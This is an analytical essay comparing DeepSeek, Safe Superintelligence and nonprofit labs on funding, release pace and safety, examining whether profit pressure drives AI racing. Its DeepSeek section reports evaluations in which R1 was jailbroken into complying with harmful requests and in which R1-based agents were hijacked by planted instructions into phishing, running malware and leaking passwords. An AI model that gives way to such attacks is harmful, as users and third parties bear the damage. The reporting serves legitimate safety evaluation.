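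### Sixteen months between V3 and V4

Whether DeepSeek looks quick or slow depends on which releases one counts.

| Date | Release | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | V2 | New base model, very cheap to run |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | New base model |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | Reasoning model built on V3 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | Update |
| 28 May 2025 | R1-0528 | Update |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | Update that combined quick answers and reasoning |
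| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | Update that handled long texts more cheaply |
| 24 April 2026 | V4 preview | New base model |
| 13 August 2026 | V4-Pro | General release |
| 10 September 2026 | V4.1 Flash | Update of the smaller V4 model |
| 17 October 2026 | V4.1-Flash-1017 | Update |

In 2025 DeepSeek released something roughly every two months, but everything from R1 to V3.2 was built on V3. The next base model, V4, came sixteen months after V3, twice as long as the gap of less than eight months between V2 and V3. International Business Times' *Can DeepSeek Compete With OpenAI, Google and Anthropic?* (2026) gives V4-Pro's size as 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice V3's 671 billion.

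DeepSeek seems to have tried to go faster. Reuters reported in February 2025 that the lab had planned to release R2, the successor to R1, in early May and now wanted it out sooner. DeepSeek never released R2. The Information reported in June that Liang wasn't satisfied with the model's performance. In August, the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train R2 on Huawei's chips, and that persistent technical problems had forced the lab to go back to Nvidia's.

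A shortage of usable chips therefore explains much of the wait. Liang told the investors that DeepSeek trained models of their current size because it lacked the computing power for larger ones, according to ifeng Finance's summary of the talk (2026). He said the lab had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-class chips and was 12 to 18 months behind the United States, according to ifeng Tech's selection of quotations (2026).

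But a founder who is raising money for chips has a reason to give a low number. In 2024 ChinaTalk quoted the analyst Dylan Patel's guess that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 such chips. Anue (2026), a Taiwanese financial news site, reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November 2026 that he had found traces of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. If he is right, American export controls constrained these labs less than it appears.

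Patience probably played some part too. After R1 became famous, customers around the world were waiting for a successor. A lab that needed their money would have been tempted to release a mediocre R2, but DeepSeek kept improving its existing models. Liang also told the investors that his staff rarely worked overtime and that he wanted assigned projects to take up no more than half their time.

He still cared about speed. He expected cost, time and user experience, in that order, to decide the competition between frontier models, and thought that arriving a few months earlier or later could change the outcome completely. He hoped to cut the American lead to six months or even three, with a fraction of the computing power, but he didn't think that driving researchers hard would help DeepSeek catch up.

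### The labs that DeepSeek hurried

DeepSeek affected its rivals' pace more clearly than revenue pressure ever affected DeepSeek's. Its R1 model performed almost as well as OpenAI's o1 at a far lower price. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, and Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Two days later, on the first day of the Lunar New Year holiday, Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max, which it advertised as better than DeepSeek's V3.

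The price war that V2 set off in 2024 had gone similarly. According to Liang, the Chinese lab Zhipu cut the price of an entry-level product five days after V2 came out, and ByteDance was the first to cut the price of its best model to match DeepSeek's. He hadn't expected other companies to follow by selling at a loss. "We just accidentally became a catfish," he said, using a Chinese business term for a newcomer that stirs up a market.

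V2 was profitable at that price because it was cheap to run, but several competitors were selling below cost. So a lab that doesn't need revenue can increase the revenue pressure on labs that do. DeepSeek also published its methods, which gave rivals a better starting point. In Gan's model, though, publishing ends the contest only if every lab does it.

### What DeepSeek published about safety

DeepSeek wrote more about safety before it was famous than just after. Its January 2024 paper on its first large language model describes a team of 20 who wrote 2,400 test questions on different kinds of harmful content. The technical report on V3 and the original paper on R1, a year later, contained no comparable evaluation. The R1 paper mentions training the model to be harmless, and reports that this made the model refuse some questions on a test of Chinese general knowledge.

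DeepSeek, which had no safety framework, released R1's weights anyway. The same month, researchers at the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database of chat histories and secret keys open to anyone on the internet.

DeepSeek published safety results for R1 in September 2025, in a revised version of its paper in *Nature*. R1 was the first major language model to go through peer review, and DeepSeek added safety details partly because the reviewers asked for them. It compared R1 with other models on public and in-house tests, in several languages and under attempts to bypass safeguards. It rated R1's safety as moderate without DeepSeek's external filter, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and as superior with the filter.

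The filter protects only DeepSeek's own service, and anyone who downloads R1 gets the moderate version. The *Nature* paper warns that users can manipulate R1 into giving dangerous instructions, that its reasoning makes such instructions more practical, and that further training can remove the protections of any public model. But DeepSeek published these warnings eight months after it released the weights.

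DeepSeek may have tested more than it disclosed. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post reported, citing one person, that the lab had evaluated its models for frontier risks such as self-replication and cyberattacks. Without published results, outsiders can't tell how thorough the tests were or whether a bad result would have stopped a release.

In December 2024 DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Zhipu, signed the AI Safety Commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to have teams attack their own models in search of serious dangers, to manage risks throughout a model's life and to be more open about safety. The commitments carried no penalties. DeepSeek released R1 less than a month later without a public safety evaluation, so the promise made little visible difference at first.

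### What outside testers found

Soon after R1's release, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania gave it 50 harmful requests from a standard set, using an automated method to bypass its safeguards. R1 complied with all 50. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which also has open weights, complied with 96%, OpenAI's GPT-4o with 86% and its o1-preview with 26%. R1 did only slightly worse than the model from Meta, a much richer company.

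The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran a larger comparison in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). It tested R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 against four American models, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. It ran DeepSeek's models on its own servers from the published weights. The main results on safety and security were:

- When the testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.
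- Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. CAISI also found that the best American model solved over 20% more software and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best. This capability gap reduces the danger somewhat, because weak safeguards matter less on a model that can do less harm.

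CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the controls on chip exports to China, and the officials it answers to wanted evidence against Chinese AI. It also tested DeepSeek's models without the external filter, which was a reasonable way to test an open model because a criminal who downloads the weights won't install the filter either. Cisco's earlier test and DeepSeek's own paper both support the broad finding, so it seems sound even if the exact ratios depend on CAISI's choice of tests.

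None of this looks like the result of revenue pressure. High-Flyer could have paid for several more months of testing, and no customer contract or impatient investor prevented it. DeepSeek's position behind the leading labs, Liang's own beliefs, and the staff's inexperience seem more likely explanations. DeepSeek had only about 200 employees at the time, most of them young researchers with little work experience elsewhere.

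He also told the investors in 2026 that DeepSeek would publish even its strongest model. His roadmap goes from agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) to models that keep learning, and then to models that develop their own successors. A lab that has promised to publish whatever it builds would find it harder to withhold a model if testing goes badly.

### Four Chinese labs with customers to find

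Other Chinese labs share most of DeepSeek's confounders, including American export controls and a late start, and most of them had to sell.

| Lab | Main sources of money | Main models, January 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer | R1, V3.1, V3.2 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | Investors and customers; Hong Kong shareholders from early 2026 | GLM-4.5, GLM-4.6, GLM-4.7, GLM-5 |
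| MiniMax | Investors and customers; Hong Kong shareholders from early 2026 | MiniMax-01, M1, M2, M2.5 |
| Moonshot | Investors and customers | Kimi k1.5, K2, K2 Thinking, K2.5 |
| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud computing | Qwen2.5-Max, Qwen3, Qwen3-Max, Qwen3.5 |

DeepSeek differed most clearly from its competitors in early 2026. The Information had reported in January that DeepSeek would release V4 around the Lunar New Year, which fell on 17 February. Moonshot released a new model in late January, and Zhipu, MiniMax and Alibaba followed in the week before the holiday. Zhipu and MiniMax had been on the stock market for about five weeks by then, so they had new shareholders to impress. DeepSeek released V4 more than two months after the holiday.

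Chip shortages can't fully explain that difference. The US government put Zhipu on its trade blacklist in January 2025, yet Zhipu went from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5, a model about twice as large, in under seven months. This supports the view that the profit motive contributes to racing, because the labs with shareholders and customers to satisfy moved faster under similar restrictions. But DeepSeek moved to Huawei's chips for V4-Pro, which is also about twice the size of GLM-5, so part of the delay came from attempting something harder. Moonshot, which did need customers, also spent at least half a year improving one base model.

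The commercial labs watched their finances more closely. When news of DeepSeek's revenue leaked in August 2026, MiniMax announced overnight that its own annual recurring revenue had risen by 500%, according to the Chinese business site TMTPost (2026). Zhipu's shareholders could respond to bad news by selling their shares on any trading day. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) puts Zhipu's market value at $95 billion in June, and Reuters' *China's DeepSeek taps CITIC Securities for domestic IPO* (2026) puts it at about $54 billion by September.

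In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fake accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. It attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic competes with all three, and nobody independent has confirmed the figures. If the figures are right, DeepSeek, which didn't need sales, still used Claude's answers, but far fewer of them than the two labs that did need sales.

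The labs differ less on safety. Zhipu and MiniMax signed the international commitments from the May 2024 Seoul summit, under which companies were to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba didn't sign. But neither Zhipu nor MiniMax had published a framework by the end of 2025, so their signatures don't show that they were more careful. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, gave DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba grades of D or D−.

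Chinese regulation probably accounts for some of the similarity. Since 2023, companies have had to test public chatbots for banned content, much of it political, and register them with the authorities. All five labs do this, but none did much more in public, and High-Flyer's money doesn't seem to have made DeepSeek an exception.

### Why Liang took outside money

Reports in April 2026 described a first funding round for DeepSeek of at least $300 million at a $10 billion valuation. By June the company had raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation that Reuters put between $52 billion and $59 billion.

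High-Flyer could no longer comfortably cover DeepSeek's costs. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* reported that the lab's revenue was 475 million yuan in the first seven months of the year. Zhang (2026), writing for the financial site Wallstreetcn, reported that it spent about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) on chips, rented servers and other infrastructure in the same months, compared with 1.2 billion yuan in all of 2025. Monthly spending had risen about sixteenfold, and revenue equalled about 4% of that spending.

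Growth in computing power on that scale is one of the stronger signs of racing. It also costs far more than a hedge fund can easily provide. ChinaTalk put High-Flyer's value at $8 billion in 2024, and DeepSeek's infrastructure bill for seven months was a fifth of that.

The other reason for raising money was to keep staff. Liang told the investors that keeping his team together was the one thing he couldn't compromise on, and that the new funding had greatly reduced the risk of losing it. Reuters reported in September that DeepSeek had nevertheless lost people to ByteDance and Xiaomi. High-Flyer's money could have supported DeepSeek as a small lab, but not at the frontier. Like OpenAI in 2017, DeepSeek wanted to keep up with its rivals before it needed investors.

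Liang set unusual terms, presumably because so many people wanted to invest:

- He put in about 20 billion yuan ($3 billion) himself, more than anyone else. Tencent contributed 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion.
- Most outsiders have no votes, because they bought into a partnership that Liang manages and not into DeepSeek itself. They are also locked in for five years.
- China's state-backed AI fund was the exception. It invested about $150 million directly and kept its voting rights, as The Decoder and Mint report.

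The state fund had at one point considered leading the round, but ended up with less than 0.3% of the company, too little to outvote Liang. The government has other ways to influence DeepSeek, though, and officials reportedly pushed it towards Huawei's chips before the state owned any of it.

These terms remove the obvious kinds of investor pressure, because shareholders can't vote out the founder or threaten to sell their shares. They can still ask for changes, and some asked for more ways to charge users. The lab was also expanding its teams for agent products, which people will pay more for than a chatbot.

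### Higher prices, more investors and a planned listing

DeepSeek raised its prices on 17 August 2026, two months after the round closed. It had launched V4-Pro at $3.48 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), then cut that to $0.87 and called the discount permanent. The new price was $3.96 at busy times, more than four times the discounted price, and $1.98 at other times. The increase mostly reversed the earlier cut, and even the busy-time price was about a quarter of the $15 Moonshot charged for Kimi K3.

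DeepSeek may have raised the price to satisfy investors or because it was short of chips. A lower price at quiet times encourages customers to shift their work to those hours, which makes sense for a lab short of computing power. But Liang had told the investors that demand barely responds to price in this range, and that even doubling the price would make little difference to use. If he believed that, he must have expected the increase to bring in money more than to ration chips.

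DeepSeek was already earning a good margin, but Liang had called it small in 2024. He said he set prices so that new equipment would pay for itself in ten months, which he equated with a sixfold return. The reported gross margin of 82.9% on developer access matches this, since it means customers paid almost six times the running cost. DeepSeek's low prices therefore came mainly from efficient models, though Liang also chose to charge less than he could have.

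Ordinary users, by contrast, paid nothing, as the app had no paid plan. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that the lab cared so little about its consumer products that it once considered closing them. In November 2026, DeepSeek began to limit free use, telling users it lacked computing power. Some reached their daily limit in under two hours, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026).

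The developers' service, which charges by use, had separate rules. China National Radio's website (2026) reports that weekly use of V4.1 Flash through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, had almost quadrupled in two months to 59.2 trillion tokens. When chips ran short, DeepSeek restricted its free users. A company under revenue pressure would have done the same, but it would probably also have offered the frustrated users a subscription, which some of them said they would gladly have bought.

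A second funding round followed almost at once and raised about 105.5 billion yuan, twice as much as the first, at a valuation of around $86 billion. According to etnet (2026), a Hong Kong financial site, the investors included China Mobile, China Telecom, Meituan and several chip companies, and the outside money again came through a single partnership.

Liang's own share fell from 81.65% to 67.4%, exactly as it would if he had bought none of the new shares when the company's registered capital rose by 21.1%. So he seems to have put in nothing this time, after supplying two-fifths of the money in June. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions such as changing a company's articles, and his own shares are now less than a percentage point above that threshold.

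A stock-market listing would probably take them below it, unless his shares carry extra votes. DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities to prepare one in Shanghai, and Bloomberg expects it in 2027. In May, Liang had said that he and his colleagues hadn't founded the company with a listing in mind. Public shareholders can sell on any trading day, which would restore the pressure that the five-year lock-up removed.

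Sales alone won't free DeepSeek from investor pressure soon. Liang estimated in May that revenue of $1 billion a year would cover all its costs, including research. By the end of July, the lab had spent more than that on infrastructure alone. It is now under much more investor pressure than revenue pressure, because it can survive without customers as long as investors keep buying its shares.

DeepSeek's releases haven't obviously sped up. Between July and November 2026 it released the final V4-Pro and two versions of V4.1 Flash, a pace no faster than in the second half of 2025. It has added more paid services, such as web search for developers at 5 yuan per 1,000 requests. It has also invested in two robotics companies, although Liang had said it was too early for robotics and his roadmap puts robots last.

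V5 will be a better test. A column on TMTPost reports that DeepSeek plans to train it on Huawei's chips and release it in 2027. If V5 comes out much less than sixteen months after V4, the reason could be pressure from investors or the chips bought with their money.

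## Paid for by investors who wait: Safe Superintelligence

DeepSeek's outside investors agreed to keep their shares for five years. The investors in Safe Superintelligence (SSI) accepted that the company would sell nothing until it had built superintelligence, and its founding statement didn't say when that would be.

### A company designed to avoid the "rat race"

In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever founded SSI with Daniel Levy, an OpenAI colleague, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple. OpenAI's treatment of safety research was already publicly disputed. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team with Sutskever, resigned and accused OpenAI of breaking a promise to give the team 20% of its computing power, according to *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* (Hetzner, 2024).

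GZERO Media's *What is safe superintelligence* quotes Sutskever telling Bloomberg that he wanted to keep the company out of a "competitive rat race". By "safe" he meant something like nuclear safety, not the content moderation that internet companies call trust and safety. He later said companies in the market face difficult trade-offs because they have to take part in the rat race. This is close to the profit-motive explanation for racing, and Sutskever designed a company around it.

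SSI's promise limits what it sells but not how fast it works. The founders plan to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Taken literally, that plan would slow the company down whenever safety fell behind. But SSI has never said how it measures either one, so outsiders can't tell whether the condition has ever slowed its work.

### What the investors bought

SSI has raised money three times, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026).

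| Date | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion |
| July 2026 | $5 billion from Nvidia (reported) | Undisclosed |

Published totals for SSI's funding range from about $2 billion to $8 billion, apparently because they include different rounds. The Decoder gives about $2 billion before Nvidia's investment, but Sutskever said in November 2025 that SSI had raised $3 billion. The $7 billion that Globes reports would match the sum of the last two rounds. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's figure of $8 billion, which matches the sum of all three. SSI and Nvidia didn't disclose the size of Nvidia's investment, so any total that includes it is uncertain.

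SSI has no revenue pressure, but its investors own shares, and shares bought at a $32 billion valuation are a good investment only if the company becomes enormously valuable. In February 2025, while SSI was negotiating that funding round, Fortune (2025) put the valuation of Anthropic, which already had customers, at around $60 billion. Investors who bought at SSI's price need the company to be worth $64 billion, more than Anthropic was then, to double their money. They still want a profit but are willing to wait for it. OpenAI once capped what its investors could earn, but Hetzner noted that SSI didn't say whether it had a similar limit.

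Having no product may even help SSI raise money. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*, a sceptical commentary on LessWrong, points out that investors will judge a company by its product and revenue once it has them. Until then, it has no sales figures to disappoint them. This probably works only while investors believe in Sutskever's ideas.

Safe Superintelligence's investors may have to wait a long time. Sutskever has estimated that AI which learns as well as a person, and so becomes superhuman, is 5 to 20 years away. Venture funds usually have to pay back their own investors after about ten years. If superintelligence takes five years, a fund that invested early can keep its shares until it arrives, but if it takes 20, the fund will need to sell them well before then. It could sell them to a larger company or on the stock market, and the new owners might be less patient.

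Investors' patience also removes little of the incentive to hurry. In Gan's model, discounting the future accounts for only about 3% of a racing lab's reluctance to slow down, and perfectly patient investors would still want SSI to win.

Sutskever may care much less about money than his investors do. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever replied that the company was focusing on research and that the answer would reveal itself. Malik (2024), a technology writer and investor, suspected when SSI launched that superintelligence was more about power and control, with money as a by-product. He was guessing from SSI's first public statements, but if he was right, having no customers doesn't remove the main reason to race.

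### Meta's offer

In the first half of 2025, Meta tried to buy SSI, and Sutskever refused. Gross, then chief executive, left for Meta's new superintelligence group. Sutskever took over his job, and Levy became president.

Sutskever told Patel that Meta made its offer while SSI was raising money at the $32 billion valuation. He said he turned it down, but Gross "in some sense said yes" and got a lot of cash as a result. He added that nobody else from SSI joined Meta. Sutskever had a reason to attribute the departure to money, because some people had wondered why a co-founder would leave if the research was going well.

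If Meta had paid $32 billion, those who invested in September 2024 would have made about six times their money in under a year. Either they were willing to wait for more or they couldn't force Sutskever to sell. His refusal suggests he didn't want a quick profit, though he may also have refused because he expected SSI to be worth far more later. The two founders responded to Meta differently, even though they had the same investors and neither had customers to satisfy.

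### Second thoughts about building in private

Patel published his interview with Sutskever on 25 November 2025. He asked whether SSI still planned a "straight shot", meaning that it would go directly to superintelligence without selling anything on the way. "Maybe," Sutskever said. He still thought it was very nice to be unaffected by daily competition in the market, but gave two reasons why SSI might change its plan:

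- Superintelligence might take a long time, which he called a pragmatic reason.
- He saw a lot of value in having the most powerful AI out in the world, where people can see what it does.

Over the previous year he had come to place more importance on releasing AI gradually and in advance. He thought that people, including most who work on AI, find it hard to imagine systems that don't exist yet, and that reading an essay about powerful AI can't compare with seeing it do things. He predicted that once AI starts to feel powerful, companies will become much more paranoid about safety, and governments and the public will want to act.

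Patel offered another argument for gradual release. Aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. A lab that builds in private until the end gives up most of that experience.

These are good reasons, and neither is openly about money. But if superintelligence is 20 years away, SSI will need either customers or several more rounds of investment, which may be part of what Sutskever meant by "pragmatic". By August 2026, some of his investors were reportedly impatient for a product. As with Anthropic's release of Claude in 2023, safety and financial reasons would favour the same decision, and outsiders would struggle to tell which mattered more.

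Sutskever also compared superintelligence to a brilliant and eager 15-year-old who knows little at first and learns to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. Even in a straight shot, he said, SSI would release its AI gradually. The company could therefore release a model that can't yet do most jobs and still say that it had kept its original promise. Such a model would also be harder to test, because it would keep learning after the pre-release tests.

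### Ten times the computing power

In the same interview Sutskever argued that SSI didn't need as much computing power as its rivals, because they use much of theirs to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects. They also need engineers and salespeople for their products, and some of their research goes into product features. He pointed out that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs. Patel objected that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, which was more than SSI had raised in total.

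Eight months later, on 27 July 2026, SSI and NVIDIA (2026) announced their deal to increase SSI's computing power tenfold. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that SSI said the increase would take 12 months. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said in the announcement.

This is consistent with what he had told Patel, that a lab can test an idea with a moderate amount of computing power but that having much more helps it build the best system. By his account, SSI had now done enough testing to start building.

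It is less clear that SSI was racing. A researcher who believed he had found the right method would want a bigger computer even if he had no rivals. Sutskever also doesn't separate research on safety from research on capabilities. He thinks AI is hard to align partly because it doesn't reliably apply what it has learned to new situations. SSI is trying to solve this problem, and a solution would also make its models more capable. So even if outsiders knew exactly how SSI used its chips, they might disagree about how much of the work was for safety.

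The deal also shows how investors can push a lab without customers to grow. According to Globes, Nvidia will probably get its money back through SSI's purchases of processors. Globes also lists Google's parent company, Alphabet, as an investor, and SSI relied mainly on Google's chips before the deal. Such investors can profit from SSI before it sells anything, as long as it keeps buying or renting computing power. Nobody has reported that Nvidia or Alphabet demanded faster growth, but they would gain from it sooner than an ordinary venture fund would.

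Nvidia invested after getting what the announcement calls "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research. SSI has not announced similar access for outside safety testers, who would ask different questions from Nvidia, which wanted to know whether the research justified more chips.

### The model rumoured for August 2026

In early August 2026, Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides had invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company would launch its first model that month. On 25 August, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, another SSI investor, wrote that he had just gained access to a new model, which he didn't name, and called it the most important release of the year. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, describes how people connected his post with SSI and with an unverified rumour that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in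 continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training.

SSI said nothing as the story grew more detailed within a day or so. Globes reported that SSI's model could apparently update its own weights while reading a document. It also reported that a researcher in Toronto claimed to have used an unnamed company's model that had knowledge of everything he had written in 15 years.

As of October 2026, the model had not launched and was still only a rumour. The people who had done most to spread the rumour owned part of the company or worked for its investors. In August, FutureSearch estimated a 38% chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026, but it has since lowered that to 8%. It thinks the most likely outcome, at 42%, is that SSI will show the public nothing before 2029. The next most likely, at 30%, is a research paper or demonstration.

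### A clean test, or no test yet

SSI looks like the cleanest test of revenue pressure among the labs in this comparison because it has no revenue. Google had an advertising business to defend, and DeepSeek sold access to its models. SSI announced its policy in advance and had kept to it for 28 months by October 2026, while commercial rivals released new models every few months. On this view, SSI has shown that a lab can stay out of the product race if its investors are willing to wait. The structural version of the profit-motive explanation allows for this, since it covers only labs that compete in the market.

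However, SSI may have had nothing to release. Anthropic held back a working chatbot in 2022, but nobody outside SSI knows whether Sutskever has ever had a model he could have launched. FutureSearch expects SSI to reach the frontier only around April 2031. Most new labs of this kind have no product either. The Economist counted 29 that researchers had founded over two years, and fewer than 35% had released anything commercial. SSI's silence is more unusual, since slightly over half of these labs had published some code.

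The sceptic has the better argument about racing. A company with nothing to sell can still race to develop AI as hard as anyone, like the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Because SSI is secretive, outsiders can't tell whether it is racing. That secrecy may also make it harder for rivals to slow down, as Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests.

Sutskever told Patel that he couldn't discuss some of his ideas because people no longer share machine-learning ideas freely. This sounds like a lab guarding a lead, or hoping to have one. But he said that releasing a new kind of AI would show other companies that something different was possible, and they would try to work out how it was done. Keeping his ideas secret could therefore slow the race a little, whether or not he intends it to.

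As for corner-cutting, SSI has published no safety framework, system card or research paper. That matters less than it would for a company with millions of users, because the public can't get dangerous instructions from a model it can't use. It matters more for the risk of losing control of an AI, which could happen inside the lab before any release. Other labs release gradually stronger models, which gives outsiders several chances to find problems. If SSI keeps to its original plan, the first model outsiders can test might also be the most dangerous one it has built.

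## Paid for by grants and public money: academic and nonprofit groups

Safe Superintelligence's investors are willing to wait for a return, but they do expect one. Governments, foundations and donors have also paid for large language models, and most of them own no part of the result. The groups they fund are the closest available test of whether the profit motive itself, and not just revenue pressure, explains racing. Unfortunately, none of these groups has come near the frontier.

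### Five groups and their funders

Yoshua Bengio founded the newest of them, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025. He wants to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. It could estimate the probability that another AI's next action will do harm, and block the action if the probability is too high. LawZero began with 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* lists the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, among the donors.

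In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million (just over US$200 million) in funding from the Canadian and German governments. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* gives Canada's share as C$150 million and Germany's as €100 million. LawZero had reported on 27 July that Nvidia also donated computing resources. Nvidia announced its much larger deal with SSI the same day. So far, LawZero has mainly published research papers.

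Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, used public money to build Apertus with Switzerland's national supercomputing centre, and released it in September 2025. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, of 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on text in more than 1,800 languages.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a Seattle nonprofit founded by Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia together promised it $152 million for open models. Late that year Ai2 released Olmo 3, with up to 32 billion parameters.

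The other two groups began before ChatGPT. EleutherAI started in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord, and the cloud company CoreWeave provided the chips for the group's largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B. BigScience, a collaboration that more than 1,200 people signed up for, trained its 176-billion-parameter model on a French public supercomputer with a government grant of computing time (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, *BLOOM*, 2022).

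### A seventyfold gap in computing power

The usual way to compare training runs is to count arithmetic operations. The figures for GPT-NeoX-20B, BLOOM and Olmo 3 in this table use the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token of training text. The Apertus team and Meta published their own figures. The research group Epoch AI estimated the figures for GPT-4 and for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI.

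| Model | Year | Chips | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI) | 2022 | 96 | 6 × 10²² |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | 2022 | 384 | 4 × 10²³ |
| Olmo 3 32B (Ai2) | 2025 | About 1,000 | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 70B (Swiss universities) | 2025 | Up to 4,096 | 7 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | Undisclosed | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | About 16,000 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | Undisclosed | 5 × 10²⁶ |

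Apertus came out two and a half years after GPT-4 and used about a third as much computing power. Grok 4, which came out two months before Apertus, used about 74 times as much as Apertus.

Alps, the supercomputer the Swiss team used, is among the ten most powerful in the world. But it has only about as many chips (10,752) as High-Flyer bought in 2021, though they are newer. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that 4,096 of them could train Apertus in about 90 days. At that rate, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about seven years on all of Alps, even if the machine were used for nothing else.

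The gap has probably widened. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of 2022, used six or seven times as much computing power as BLOOM.

LawZero's new funding does little to change this. All C$300 million would pay for about two weeks of OpenAI's experiments, based on the $5–6 billion a year that Patel mentioned to Sutskever.

### Competing to be first among open models

These groups do compete. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) wrote in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that, to the best of their knowledge, their model was the largest of its type with public weights. Hernández-Cano and colleagues called Apertus the leading "fully open" language model, meaning one whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. Three months later, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) claimed in *Olmo 3* that theirs was the strongest fully open reasoning model.

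Each group defines a category narrow enough for it to come first. The Apertus team also claimed that its model was the largest fully open one to date, although BLOOM has two and a half times as many parameters. The claim holds if size means training computation, or if BLOOM does not count as fully open because its licence forbids some uses.

They also measure themselves against companies. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2's paper on its previous models, compares them with Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. It emphasises how well Ai2's models perform for the amount of computation used in training, a comparison that a lab with few chips has a chance of winning.

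EleutherAI began as a response to GPT-3, which its rival OpenAI described in May 2020 without releasing the weights. Within weeks, EleutherAI's founders set out to reproduce the model and give it away. Their GPT-NeoX-20B largely followed GPT-3's design, and they worked out its learning rate (how strongly each step of training changes the model) from the settings OpenAI had published. It had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. BigScience made BLOOM one billion parameters larger than GPT-3, which was almost certainly deliberate.

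If replying to a rival's release is a sign of racing, EleutherAI raced even though it had nothing to sell. It wanted outside researchers to have access to large models. Black and colleagues argued that this access was critical to AI safety because many interesting capabilities appear only in large models. Anthropic's founders also thought safety research needed large models, but Anthropic kept its first chatbot private.

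Once other groups had published large models, EleutherAI also stopped competing to build them, which is rare. It turned to studying how models work inside and how to test them. This suggests that its members cared more about access than winning, since a lab that mainly wanted to win would have carried on if it could. But they couldn't have afforded to keep up for much longer anyway.

Scientists have long raced each other without products to sell, because whoever publishes first gets most of the credit. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied this in structural biology, where a public database records objective measures of each protein structure's quality. The most promising structures attracted the most competition, and researchers finished them faster but with worse results. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first.

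This is better evidence that people will cut corners without a profit motive than anything from the five AI groups. Being first affects careers, and so salaries, but these researchers weren't trying to sell anything or enrich a shareholder. However, they neglected the quality of their own results, and a poor protein structure is much easier to correct than a dangerous AI system.

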